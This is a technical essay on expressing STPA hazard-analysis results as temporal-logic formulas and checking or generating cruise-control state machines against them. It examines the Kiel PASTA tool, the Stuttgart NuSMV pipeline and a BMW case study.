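The stronger formula implies the original one, so the two place the same requirement on a controller whose inputs are free. Real distances are not quite free inputs. If the gap can move by only one value per step, it cannot jump from brakeDist to accDist, and the "too early" formula constrains the controller only at safeDist.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, and realizable if some controller, choosing each output based only on the inputs so far, makes it true for every possible sequence of inputs. The "too early" formula is both satisfiable and realizable, since a controller that never accelerates satisfies it on every input sequence.

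Adding a second requirement can make a specification unrealizable while leaving it satisfiable. In the cruise control, whether the car may accelerate at safeDist was a matter of judgement. Suppose one analyst decides that it should, which gives G(dist = safeDist → accelerate), and another records accelerating too early as unsafe for accDist. Both formulas are true on a trace where the gap stays at safeDist forever and the car keeps accelerating, so a satisfiability check passes. But no controller can satisfy both, because it has to accelerate at safeDist, and if the next reading is accDist, it has accelerated too early.

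The classic paper on building controllers from such formulas is Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989). Pnueli's *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (2006) traces the subject back to 1965, when Alonzo Church asked whether one can decide if a circuit exists that meets a given specification, and construct it if so. The first solutions came in 1969. Around 1981, two researchers working separately on temporal logic concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. Pnueli comments that solutions based on this are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. Rosner argued in 1988 that a controller must meet its specification in every environment, including a hostile one. According to a note on Abadi, Lamport and Wolper's *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, several people arrived at the idea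 at about the same time, and the word "realizability" comes from intuitionistic logic.

Pnueli treats the question of whether a controller can satisfy a formula as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the controller responds with outputs, and the controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A winning strategy is a working controller. If no winning strategy exists, the formula is unrealizable, either because it is inconsistent or because the controller would have to know future inputs to satisfy it.

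The two Kiel papers differ on whether commands can be sent too early. The 2024 paper states that the generated state machines may violate these formulas. In 2025 Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote that their construction rules prevent commands from being sent too early anyway. By the argument above, this is true for free inputs only if the machine never sends the command outside the context. The cruise control printed in the 2025 paper fails this test for the decelerate command. Its decelerate state has no transition for a gap of exactly safeDist, so when the gap widens from brakeDist to safeDist, the car keeps decelerating. If the gap then returns to brakeDist, the controller was already decelerating one step before the context began. The general claim is therefore wrong, although the paper's list has no "too early" entry for decelerate and braking slightly early does little harm.

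### "Not provided" has no deadline

The Kiel "at least once" formula for "not provided" doesn't say when the command must come. The following trace satisfies it for decelerate at brakeDist:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | brakeDist | brakeDist | brakeDist | brakeDist | stopDist |
| Output (command) | none | none | none | decelerate | stop |

The controller does not brake for three steps while the gap shrinks, then brakes when the car is almost at the minimum distance. The condition brakeDist stops holding at step 4 because the gap has shrunk further. By then the controller has decelerated once, which is enough to satisfy the formula.

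The formula for "too late" excludes this trace because it requires decelerate at step 0. It still allows the controller to brake at step 0 and then stop braking while the context holds, which the formula for "stopped too soon" excludes. Together the two formulas are equivalent to G(v → a), the every-step reading of "not provided" that Petzold and von Hanxleden set aside. The "too late" formula requires the command at the first step of each stretch in which the context holds, and the "stopped too soon" formula requires it to continue until the context ends. The "too late" formula alone also implies the "not provided" formula, which only requires the command at least once, so an analyst who has entered "too late" for some command and context gains nothing by also entering "not provided".

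The missing deadline makes no difference for a controller facing free inputs. If the controller doesn't send the command at the first step of the context, the context may end at the next step, which violates the "not provided" formula. The controller can be sure of satisfying the formula only by sending the command immediately. Petzold and von Hanxleden generate machines that do this, but they present it as a choice, because the rules cannot determine the right moment.

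The deadline matters again when the inputs are constrained. Suppose an engineer checks a hand-built controller together with a traffic model in which the gap always takes at least ten steps to cross brakeDist. The controller can then wait nine steps and still satisfy the formula in every run.

### Which formulas are safety properties

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of safety and liveness properties that logicians still use. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that makes the property true. Under these definitions, the six Kiel formulas are classified as follows.

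| Type | Class | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | Safety | At the step where the controller sends the command |
| Too late | Safety | At the first step of the context |
| Too early | Safety | One step after the command, when the context begins |
| Applied too long | Safety | At the first step after the context |
| Stopped too soon | Safety | At the step where the command stops |
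| Not provided | Neither | When the context ends without the command, or never |

"Not provided" is not a safety property because a controller that never brakes during an endless brakeDist violates it, yet at every step it could still begin to brake. Nor is it a liveness property, because once the gap has passed through brakeDist without any braking, nothing later can repair the violation. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither, and the "not provided" formula can be rewritten as an "until". They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In this formula, the safety property is the part with R, which means that no stretch of the context ends before the command has come. The liveness property is the part with F, which means that the command comes at some time after the start of each stretch.

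Petzold and von Hanxleden introduced desired control actions so that their models would cover liveness as well as safety. For a command that the controller should send, their paper prescribes the "not provided" formula, whose F part expresses the liveness. The construction rules for the state machine are stricter and make it send the command at the first step of the context. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a requirement to send it at that step is a safety property, because if the command is missed then, nothing later can undo the violation.

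Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is realizable can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. According to Pnueli, this 1989 result discouraged research on the subject for a long time. For the simplest safety specifications, which require a condition to hold at every step, a controller can be computed in time linear in the size of the state graph, though the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Five of the six Kiel formulas are of this kind if the state includes the previous step's input and output.

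### When two constraints conflict

Suppose an analyst of an automated car finds that not braking is hazardous when a pedestrian is ahead. Another entry, perhaps written on a different day, records that braking hard is hazardous when a car is close behind. The formulas are

G(pedestrian → brake)

G(carBehind → ¬brake).

Each formula is realizable on its own. Together they imply G ¬(pedestrian ∧ carBehind), meaning that a pedestrian never steps out while another car is close behind. Many traces have this property, so the pair is satisfiable, but it is not realizable because the controller does not decide when pedestrians step out.

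At one point, the Kiel correctness proof treats a pair of formulas of the form v → a and v → ¬a as unsatisfiable. The pair is unrealizable, but any trace where v never holds satisfies it. The proof still holds because it assumes from the start that the entries don't conflict. However, an engineer who tested that assumption with a satisfiability checker would miss the conflict.

A context table exposes the conflict because it has a row for every combination of values, including those that neither entry mentions:

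| Pedestrian ahead | Car close behind | Is braking hazardous? | Is not braking hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row has "Yes" in both columns, which is the kind of conflict Thomas's consistency condition is meant to detect. The method can find a conflict only if the table includes its row. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's cruise control had three variables with five values each, which makes 125 combinations. They kept 25, chosen so that every pair of values from different variables appears at least once. A conflict that depends on two variables will still show up in such a table, but one that depends on particular values of all three has only a one-in-five chance of being included.

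Even a complete table can omit conflicts between different commands, because Thomas's condition checks only whether the same command is both required and forbidden. For example, a pedestrian may require "stop" while a car close behind requires the gentler "decelerate". The condition does not detect this conflict, but the Kiel controllers can send only one command at a time, so they cannot meet both requirements.

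Other conflicts arise only across two steps. Suppose a simpler cruise control has no separate stop command and must decelerate at both brakeDist and stopDist. The analyst, thinking of a gap that has opened up again, adds that decelerate must not be applied too long at brakeDist. The resulting formula requires the controller to stop decelerating whenever brakeDist ends, whether the gap has grown or shrunk. If the car ahead brakes hard, the gap shrinks to stopDist, and the controller must both stop decelerating and decelerate. No single row shows this conflict, but a realizability check would find it.

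Real traffic rules also conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore, where one official driving handbook suggests leaving one metre when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a car passing it has to break one of the rules, unless the lane is wide enough for both vehicles and the metre between them.

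The usual remedy is to rank the constraints. If the pedestrian comes first, the second formula becomes

G((carBehind ∧ ¬pedestrian) → ¬brake),

and the pair is realizable. But the last row of the table is as hazardous as before. The new formula simply no longer covers it, so a model checker reports that the controller satisfies every constraint, even on a run where the car behind crashes into it. An engineer who reads only the formulas cannot see that anybody gave something up. A better solution, where it exists, is to change the design so that the row becomes less dangerous, for instance with sensors that detect pedestrians early enough for gentle braking.

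The ranking has to come from outside the logic. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, quote a 2021 German law on automated driving. When damage to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the car's accident prevention system must give the highest priority to human life. When the unavoidable risk is to human life either way, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The law therefore puts a pedestrian's life ahead of damage to a bumper, but it does not settle the row in the table if the people in the car behind could die too.

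Another way to remove the conflict is to add an assumption about the environment. Pnueli discusses an arbiter, a program that hands a shared resource to one client at a time and must serve them all. The specification is unrealizable because a client might never release the resource, so it needs the assumption that clients do. For the car, a similar assumption would be that following drivers keep their distance. The constraints are then realizable, but the guarantee doesn't hold when a driver tailgates.

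### Steps and seconds

LTL has no unit of time. The Kiel formula for "too late" requires the command at the first step of the context, but the length of a step depends on how often the controller runs. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 30 centimetres in a step of 10 milliseconds and 15 metres in a step of half a second. The formula is the same in both cases, and it does not constrain what happens between steps.

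Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches a time interval to the operators. F[0, 0.3] p means that p holds at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds. The constraint against decelerating too late could then read

G(dist = brakeDist → F[0, 0.3](decelerate ∨ ¬(dist = brakeDist))).

The formula requires that whenever the gap is brakeDist, within 0.3 seconds either the controller decelerates or the gap changes. Without the exception for a changed gap, the controller would have to brake even if the gap had recovered after a tenth of a second. The formula is more lenient than the LTL version, since it allows a short delay. It also limits later pauses in braking to 0.3 seconds, because it applies at every moment of the context, not just the first.

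If the controller runs exactly every 0.1 seconds, LTL can express the same deadline by counting three steps:

G(v → (a ∨ X(a ∨ ¬v) ∨ XX(a ∨ ¬v) ∨ XXX(a ∨ ¬v))).

This gets long for short steps, and it is wrong as soon as somebody changes the rate at which the controller runs.

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković proposed in 2004, adds conditions on measured quantities. A formula can contain "the gap is between 10 and 25 metres" instead of "dist is brakeDist", and "the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more" instead of "the controller sends decelerate". It can therefore rule out braking that is too gentle, which v and a cannot represent. A program can also calculate by how much a drive satisfied or violated such a formula, so it can rate a drive that exceeded the required gap by 20 centimetres as worse than one that exceeded it by 10 metres.

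Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic are harder to use for proofs than LTL. For metric temporal logic over continuous time, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable, although the problem becomes decidable if formulas cannot require something to happen at one exact instant. Engineers therefore often use the two logics to check recorded or simulated drives, one at a time. Petzold and von Hanxleden mention signal temporal logic as an alternative but choose LTL, for which automatic checking of finite models is routine.

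A deadline also needs a number, which the hazard analysis doesn't supply. Thomas's column for commands that are hazardous if they come too late contains only yes or no, as does the Kiel entry type. The 0.3 seconds would have to come from the two cars' speeds and braking strength.

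## State machines generated from the formulas

Engineers who have a consistent set of formulas still need a controller that satisfies them. They can draw a statechart by hand and check it with a model checker. Petzold and von Hanxleden instead use fixed rules to turn the entries of the hazard analysis into a statechart, and prove that it satisfies the formulas, with one exception. They call the result the core of a safe behaviour model, because it chooses commands but does not read sensors or drive motors.

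The rules are part of PASTA, a Visual Studio Code extension. An analyst types the STPA as text, and PASTA draws the control structure and checks the entries. Model checking was still planned when Petzold and von Hanxleden described the extension in *Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023). A year later, PASTA could generate formulas and state machines.

PASTA writes its state machines in SCCharts (Sequentially Constructive Statecharts), a language that the Kiel group developed for safety-critical controllers. An SCChart runs in steps called ticks. According to Hamann's bachelor's thesis at Kiel, *Safety Analysis of the Steam Boiler in SCCharts* (2024), in each tick the active state checks its outgoing transitions in order of priority and takes the first one whose condition is true. An ordinary transition cannot fire in the tick in which the machine entered the state. If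 no condition is true, the machine stays in its current state, and the generated controllers keep sending the same command.

### Building the cruise control

The rules first create one state for each command and a NoAction state for sending no command. The cruise control therefore begins with four states and no transitions. When the machine enters a state, it sets an output variable to that state's command. Petzold and von Hanxleden considered but rejected a separate state for every combination of command and context, because the number of states grows too fast and most of the distinctions are unnecessary. The cruise control would have needed twelve states besides NoAction.

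The conditions on the transitions come from the contexts. In PASTA, an analyst can define each value of a variable as a range of numbers. For example, the value brakeDist becomes "dist > minDist and dist < safeDist", where minDist and safeDist are distances that other code has to supply. The value safeDist means that dist exactly equals the number safeDist.

The rules first handle entries of type "not provided". For each one, they add a transition from every other state to the command's state, with the context as its condition. UCA3 (decelerate not provided at brakeDist) adds three transitions into the decelerate state, from NoAction, accelerate and stop. The machine therefore decelerates at the first step of the context, although the formula would allow it to wait. Entries of type "too late" need the same transitions, so UCA5 adds no new ones. The rules treat desired control actions the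 same way. If the car should accelerate at accDist, they add three transitions into the accelerate state, and if it must stop at stopDist, they add three into the stop state.

For an entry of type "provided", the rules add a transition from the command's state to NoAction, with the context as its condition. UCA1 forbids accelerating at brakeDist, so the rules would add a transition from accelerate to NoAction. But the machine already moves from accelerate to decelerate when the gap is brakeDist, and a second transition with the same condition would make its behaviour ambiguous. In such cases the rules omit the new transition or narrow its condition so that it is false whenever another transition can fire.

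"Applied too long" may require splitting a state. The formula depends on whether the context held while the controller was sending the command, and a single state per command does not record this. UCA2 states that the car must not go on accelerating after accDist has ended. The rules proceed as follows:

1. Make a copy of the accelerate state that stands for "accelerating, and the gap is accDist".
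2. Redirect to the copy every transition that enters accelerate while the gap is accDist. The original keeps only those that enter at other values.
3. Give the copy the original's outgoing transitions.
4. Add a transition from the original to the copy for when the gap becomes accDist.
5. Add a transition from the copy to NoAction for when the gap is no longer accDist and no other transition fires.

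In this example, every transition into accelerate has accDist as its condition, so no transition into the original can fire. PASTA deletes the original and keeps only the copy.

For "stopped too soon", the rules split the state in the same way, but they add a condition to each transition out of the copy, that the context no longer holds, instead of adding a new transition. UCA4 concerns decelerating at brakeDist, so the machine cannot leave the decelerate copy while the gap is brakeDist. Only the copy remains in this case too.

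Applied as written, the rules would not produce either split in the cruise control, because the existing transitions already satisfy the formulas. PASTA evidently splits the states anyway. The published machine has a state named "accelerate (dist>safeDist)", and one of its four outgoing transitions can never fire because the other three cover every case.

The machine has eleven transitions. The table shows which state it is in after each reading of the gap, with the previous state on the left.

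| Previous state | accDist | safeDist | brakeDist | stopDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoAction | accelerate | NoAction | decelerate | stop |
| accelerate | accelerate | NoAction | decelerate | stop |
| decelerate | accelerate | decelerate | decelerate | stop |
| stop | accelerate | stop | decelerate | stop |

The command depends only on the gap in three of the four columns, but in the safeDist column it also depends on the previous command. The transition from accelerate to NoAction at safeDist must come from an entry beyond the five the paper lists, one that forbids accelerating there. No entry covers decelerating or stopping at safeDist, so the machine keeps sending either command if it was already doing so.

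In Thomas's version, a controller sends nothing in a context where the required behaviour R is false for every command. An analyst may therefore not expect the Kiel machines to continue the current action in an unmentioned context. A blank cell for an accelerate command could leave a car accelerating in a situation the analyst never considered.

### The theorem and its assumptions

In 2024 Petzold and von Hanxleden proved that no trace of a machine built by these rules violates any of its formulas, except possibly those of type "too early". They proved this separately for each of the other five types, by contradiction.

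For the "provided" type, suppose the machine violates UCA1 by accelerating at a step where the gap is brakeDist. If it was already accelerating one step earlier, it would have left the accelerate state, because a transition out of that state has brakeDist as its condition. If it was doing something else, it must have taken a transition into accelerate that fires at brakeDist. The rules add such a transition only for an entry that requires accelerating at brakeDist, and that entry would contradict UCA1.

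The machine cannot make the "stopped too soon" error, in which it decelerates at brakeDist and stops decelerating at the next step although the gap is still brakeDist. Whenever it decelerates at brakeDist, it is in the copy of the decelerate state, because every way of decelerating at brakeDist leads there. To stop decelerating, it must take a transition out of the copy, and all those transitions require that the gap is not brakeDist.

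The most demanding of the theorem's three assumptions is that no two entries contradict each other. The proof for "provided" covers only a requirement and a prohibition with the same context, but different contexts can also hold at once, as with the pedestrian ahead and the car close behind. The assumption must therefore rule out contradictions in every situation where two contexts overlap.

It must also cover conflicts that arise over two steps, like the one in the simpler cruise control without a stop command. The rules still produce a machine from that controller's entries, but the theorem does not apply to it because the entries conflict. When the gap shrinks from brakeDist to stopDist, the machine follows the "applied too long" entry and moves to NoAction. It sends no command for one step, with the car already closer than the minimum distance, and then decelerates again.

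The second assumption is that the controller sends only one command at a time. This suits cruise control, but an automated car has to steer and brake at the same time. Engineers could build separate machines for steering and speed and run them in parallel. The proof would then apply to each machine separately, as long as neither depends on the other's commands.

The third assumption is that the first step only sets up the system. An SCChart's ordinary transitions cannot fire in the tick in which it starts, so the generated controller sends nothing in that tick. If a driver switches the cruise control on when the gap is already brakeDist, the controller starts to decelerate one tick later. This delay hardly matters with ticks of a few milliseconds, but it violates some of the formulas, taken literally. One formula in the 2024 example requires the controller to send stop whenever the time gap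 is zero. The variable for the time gap starts at zero, so the formula is false at step 0 unless other code sets the variable first.

### Commands that come too early

The theorem leaves out "too early", and the 2025 claim by Petzold and von Hanxleden that their rules prevent such commands anyway fails for decelerate, as explained earlier. The transitions in the table above give this trace when the gap touches the safe distance between two spells of being too short:

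| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | safeDist | brakeDist | safeDist | brakeDist |
| Output (command) | none | decelerate | decelerate | decelerate |

The controller is decelerating at step 2, one step before the gap becomes brakeDist again. If an analyst added a "too early" entry for decelerate, PASTA would generate the same machine and the formula would be false.

The formula concerns whether the controller is sending the command just before the context begins, regardless of when it started. The claim looked right because the rules let the machine enter a command's state only in a context that calls for the command, so the machine *starts* to decelerate only once the gap is too short.

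This happens only when the distance equals safeDist exactly, which would be rare if distances were arbitrary real numbers. However, PASTA declares its numerical variables as integers, and a sensor that reports whole centimetres will quite often give exactly that value.

The same problem arises in more situations in the 2024 machine. It leaves its decelerate state only if the time gap is zero, or if the time gap is long enough and the car is slower than the driver's chosen speed. Suppose the driver has chosen 100 km/h and the car is doing 110 km/h downhill when it comes too close to the car ahead. It brakes, and at 105 km/h the time gap is long enough again. Neither condition is met, so the car keeps braking until its speed drops below 100 km/h. If another car cuts in during that time, the controller will already be decelerating when the time gap becomes too short.

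This extra braking is a nuisance and might surprise a driver behind, but it does not bring the car closer to the one in front. The analyst can remove it from the 2025 machine with an "applied too long" entry for decelerate at brakeDist. This adds a transition from decelerate to NoAction at safeDist, so the machine decelerates only while the gap is brakeDist.

Such an entry isn't always available. If a command has two contexts, the machine may rightly be sending it in one of them when the other begins. Suppose the controller must also decelerate whenever the car exceeds the speed limit. If a speeding car then comes too close to the car ahead, it was already decelerating one step before the formula allows. The deceleration was correct, and the formula is wrong because it contains only one context.

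### What engineers have to add by hand

The generated cruise control takes the values of dist, minDist and safeDist as input and outputs the name of a command. For their robots, Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote by hand the code that reads the sensors, calculates the safe distance, turns the command into a new speed and passes that speed to the motors. In the 2024 version, the engineer also has to set the initial speed, update the speed at each step and calculate the time gap. Petzold and von Hanxleden considered collecting this information in the STPA but concluded that a system developer should supply it, since the safety analyst may not know it.

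They argue that the guarantee still holds because the additions do not change how the machine chooses a command. This is a good argument for code that only supplies inputs and uses the output, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of inputs, including any that the sensor code produces.

But the theorem also assumes that the entries do not conflict, and the added code can break this assumption. Suppose an engineer fixes minDist at 2 metres and calculates safeDist as the distance the car covers in two seconds. At a walking pace of half a metre per second, safeDist is 1 metre, which is less than the minimum. Now let the gap be 1.5 metres. It is larger than safeDist, so the car should accelerate, and smaller than minDist, so the car should stop. The printed transitions give this trace:

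| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Output (command) | none | accelerate | stop | accelerate | stop |

The car jerks forward towards a vehicle it is already too close to. To prevent this, the engineer only has to keep safeDist above minDist, but neither the hazard analysis nor the generated machine includes this condition.

Other mistakes leave all the formulas true. In the 2024 example, the controller must send stop when the time gap, an integer, is zero. If the added code calculates the gap in whole seconds and rounds down, the car stops whenever it is less than one second behind the car ahead. If the code uses milliseconds, the car stops only when the two cars are practically touching. The machine and its formulas are the same in both cases. A sign error in the code that turns "decelerate" into a new speed would also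 leave the formulas true.

Some additions do change how the controller chooses a command. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that the cruise control Abdulkhaleq and Wagner drew by hand contains the same four states as their generated one. But the hand-drawn version encloses those states in a larger one and adds a separate state for when the cruise control is off. The generated machine has no off state because the process model has no variable for it. If an engineer adds one, the controller won't decelerate at brakeDist in that state, so the formulas for decelerate will be false there. They would have to be rewritten to apply only while the cruise control is on. Petzold and von Hanxleden planned to generate such enclosing states automatically, but had not settled how to generate the transitions between them.

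Checking the finished model again is more reliable. PASTA attaches the formulas to the statechart as annotations, and the model checker in KIELER, the Kiel group's modelling software, can test them. Hamann notes that the checker needs a declared range for every integer variable. It can find the jerking car only if the declared ranges allow minDist to exceed safeDist. If the engineer declares ranges that rule this out, somebody has to make sure that the real code stays within them.

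### Robots, trains and a steam boiler

Petzold and von Hanxleden tried the cruise control on two LEGO Mindstorms robots with wheels and ultrasonic sensors. According to their video record, *adaptive_cruise_control.mp4* (2024), the first robot followed a line and repeatedly changed its speed. The second ran the generated controller, along with a separate line-following program that kept it driving straight. The researchers report that the controller worked as intended.

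They repeated the exercise with a cruise control with a chosen speed and with a problem from railway research, in which two trains approach each other on a single track, dock so that passengers can change trains, undock, and go back the way they came. The generated controller for the trains has eleven states. They added the code for the hardware, left the generated logic unchanged, and ran several scenarios, in which the robots behaved safely.

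These trials show that the generated machines compile, run on real hardware and work with a real sensor. The railway case also shows that the rules can handle a task with successive phases, which is quite different from keeping a distance. A gross error, such as a missing transition into the stop state, would probably have caused a collision.

The trials are weak evidence of safety. The paper does not give the number of runs, the speeds or the smallest gap, so readers cannot tell how close the robots came to a collision. The same two people did the hazard analysis, wrote the rules and chose the scenarios, so the trials could easily miss a danger that the analysis overlooked. A toy robot also stops within a short distance, so a delay that would matter at motorway speed may have no visible effect. Petzold and von Hanxleden expect the method to save time, since a hazard analysis is necessary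 anyway, but they did not measure how long engineers take with and without it.

Hamann tried PASTA on a larger system, a steam boiler that researchers have used as a test problem since the 1990s. The controller has to keep the water level within limits even when pumps or sensors fail. The hazard analysis grew so large that Hamann had to simplify it and leave parts out. Hamann built the statechart by hand instead of using PASTA's formula generation, so the thesis does not test the rules at this scale.

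Connecting the parts of a large model can be hard. Hamann's components each compiled and ran on their own, but the complete model did not compile, because it contained loops in which parts depended on each other within the same tick, and the compiler could not put them in order. A generated core linked to many sensors and other controllers could have the same problem. This failure is comparatively safe, because it happens before the model can be put in a vehicle.

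### Synthesis as a game

The Kiel rules translate each entry separately, and the analyst must have removed all conflicts beforehand. Game-based synthesis, which goes back to Pnueli and Rosner, searches for a controller that satisfies all the formulas together, whatever the inputs are. If no such controller exists, the search shows this.

For safety formulas that look back only one step, the search is short enough to do by hand on a small example. A position in the game consists of the latest input and the latest output. The program starts with all positions and deletes each one from which some next input leaves the controller without a permitted response. It then keeps deleting positions from which some next input forces the controller into a deleted position, until there are no more to delete. From any remaining position, the controller can always respond without breaking a formula.

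In the simpler cruise control without a stop command, the program deletes the position in which the gap is brakeDist and the controller is decelerating, because if the gap then shrinks to stopDist, the entries conflict and the controller has no permitted response. In every other position, the next gap may be brakeDist, where the only permitted response is to decelerate. Since this leads to the deleted position, the program deletes all the others too, and the formulas are unrealizable. The Kiel rules build a machine from the same entries without giving a warning.

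The search can also account for "too early" entries. If the inputs are free, the program deletes the position in which the controller decelerates at safeDist, so the resulting controller does not decelerate there. When a "too early" entry conflicts with another entry, the program reports the conflict, whereas the Kiel rules ignore the "too early" entry.

The disadvantage of solving a game is the amount of computation. The cruise control has 16 positions, from four gap values and four possible outputs, and each added variable multiplies that number, as it does the rows of a context table. The Kiel machine has four states however many variables appear in its conditions, unless an entry forces a split that leaves both copies in use. It compares distances directly, without enumerating their values. An engineer can also read it and check it against the hazard analysis, whereas a controller from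 a game can be a long list of positions and responses with no obvious structure.

Kuhlmann (2014), in *LTL specifications for Highway Lane Changing Maneuvers of Highly Automated Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft, applied automated synthesis to driving. The formulas came from traffic rules, the driver's wishes about speed and comfort, and other road users' expectations of how a car behaves, not from hazard analysis. To reduce the computation, Kuhlmann used a method by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues that plans over a short horizon and replans as the car moves. The thesis focuses on when to change lanes. It leaves out emergency manoeuvres and the lower-level controller that steers the car along its path, and it assumes that the sensors provide a good picture of the surroundings. Like the Kiel machines, a controller synthesized this way therefore depends on code outside the proof.

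## Model checking of vehicle controllers against the formulas

Engineers who already have a controller can check it against the formulas instead of generating a new one. The Stuttgart group built tools for this and tried them on a cruise control system at BMW. Other teams have checked driving software against properties that did not come from STPA, and in two cases they found faults in the software of a real vehicle.

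### The Stuttgart pipeline

The work starts in XSTAMPP, the group's STPA program, which stores the hazard analysis and writes the formulas by the Stuttgart rules. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then proceed in four steps:

1. An engineer draws the controller by hand in Stateflow, the statechart editor of the modelling program Simulink. The chart contains the variables of the process model and one called controlAction, whose values are the commands. The states set controlAction, and the safety requirements supply the conditions on the transitions.
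2. A program translates the chart into the input language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker, and adds the formulas. If the names in the chart and the hazard analysis don't match, the program stops with a message.
3. NuSMV checks every formula.
4. If a formula fails, the engineer uses the counterexample to change a transition condition or an initial value in the state where the violation occurred, and runs the check again until every formula holds.

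The checking itself is fast because NuSMV represents large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing each state. The chart for the group's LEGO robot had nine states, and its translation, with all its variables, had about 2.3 × 10¹⁷. NuSMV checked the translation in 0.29 seconds.

The fourth step changes the chart but never the formula, which is a weakness if the formula is wrong. For example, an engineer following the procedure would have to change the chart to satisfy the incorrect formula mentioned earlier, which forbids decelerating when the gap is too short.

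### What the translation changes

MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, defines Stateflow's behaviour only informally, so a translator has to choose an interpretation. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's program does not handle Stateflow's inner transitions, the junctions where transitions join, or history junctions, which return a chart to the state it was last in.

The program also replaces every decimal number with a whole number between a minimum and a maximum, because NuSMV searches finite models. BMW's cruise control, described below, had a desired time gap of 2.4 seconds in its tests, which a model that counts whole seconds cannot represent. If the model rounds down, it treats a gap of 2.2 seconds as equal to the desired gap, although it is too short. Counting in tenths of a second would solve this but give the variable ten times as many values.

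The translation also changes the timing, which is less obvious. In the translated train-door controller that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner present, the next state depends on the current state and inputs, so the controller reacts one step after an input changes. A cruise control translated this way could produce the following trace.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (dist) | accDist | brakeDist | brakeDist |
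| Output (command) | none | accelerate | decelerate |

The chart is sensible, but step 1 violates G(dist = brakeDist → ¬accelerate). If the gap can change freely, every chart that ever accelerates violates this formula. The Stuttgart rule for withheld commands allows for the delay by using the X ("next") operator, but the rule for forbidden commands does not. Whether a chart that accelerates passes therefore depends on how the model restricts its inputs.

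Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that nobody has proved the translation correct. A proof would help, because the train-door file declares controlAction but never assigns it a value, and NuSMV lets an unassigned variable take any value at any step. The modelled controller could therefore send the close command with a person in the doorway, whatever the chart contains. The assignment may be missing only because the printed file is abbreviated.

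### The BMW cruise control

*An Industrial Case Study on the Evaluation of a Safety Engineering Approach* (Abdulkhaleq, Vöst and colleagues, 2016) applied the pipeline to BMW's active cruise control with stop-and-go. The system holds a speed between 30 and 210 km/h and uses a radar and a camera to follow the car ahead. In a traffic jam it brakes to a standstill and moves off again. The team included a BMW engineer and John Thomas, whose context tables the method uses. BMW's cruise-control architect reviewed the results.

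The software sends two safety-critical commands, an acceleration signal and a deceleration signal. The study produced these numbers:

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Accidents to which the software could contribute | 6 |
| Hazards | 9 |
| Unsafe control actions (10 for acceleration, 11 for deceleration) | 21 |
| Refined unsafe control actions, each with one formula | 86 |
| Causal scenarios | 123 |
| Causal factors | 35 |
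| Generated test cases | 230 |
| Test cases linked to a safety requirement | 180 |
| Test cases driven on the road | 20 |
| Test cases passed on the road | 18 |

The 123 causal scenarios describe how the 21 unsafe control actions could come about. In one of them, the radar delivers wrong data, the software misjudges the time gap, and the car accelerates towards a vehicle that is too close. The 35 causal factors are the causes of accidents to which the software controller can contribute, such as not receiving the status of the driver's seat belt. The paper doesn't explain how the two lists are related. The formulas came only from the 86 refined unsafe control actions.

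### From 1,200 combinations to 30

To refine the 21 entries, the team needed the contexts in which each command is hazardous. Of the software's 11 process-model variables, six matter for both commands:

- current speed (six values)
- the controller's own state (five values: stop, standby, accelerate, cruise and decelerate)
- time gap (five values)
- brake pedal, gas pedal and "activation preventer" (two values each), the last being a combined signal from the seat belt, doors, gear and so on that switches the cruise control off

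Multiplying these gives 1,200 combinations for each command, too many to judge by hand. The team used pairwise coverage, the method from the robot study that covers every pair of values but not every combination. Speed and state alone have 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, so the table needs at least 30 rows. The team's software chose values for the other variables so that 30 rows were enough.

As in that study, a danger that depends on a particular combination of three variables, such as speed, state and time gap, has at most a one-in-five chance of appearing in the table.

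The reduction also affects dangers that the analysts do see. The first formula in the paper is

Under the formula G((activation preventer off ∧ brake not pressed ∧ state = stop ∧ gas pedal not pressed ∧ speed unknown ∧ time gap = 0) → ¬accelerate), the controller must not accelerate whenever it is in the stop state with the activation preventer off, neither pedal pressed, the speed unknown and the time gap zero.

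Accelerating with a time gap of zero is presumably dangerous at any speed, but this formula forbids it for only one combination of values. The full table has 240 rows with a time gap of zero, while a 30-row table has exactly six, one for each speed. The three formulas printed in the paper each fix a value for all six variables. If the other 83 do the same, the controller could accelerate in about 230 of those 240 situations without violating any formula that forbids accelerating. Many of the 240 cannot occur on a road, but nobody examined which.

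Analysts can avoid this by generalising from the rows they see. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did this for the robot. Their rule that it must stop when the time gap is zero mentions no other variable. Analysts then use the pairwise table as a set of prompts and rely on their own judgement to cover the missing rows.

### Five failures in the model and two on the road

The BMW chart had 18 states, four of which enclosed others, and 23 transitions. Five of the 86 formulas failed the first check. The team used the counterexamples to revise the chart and checked it again, and all 86 formulas held.
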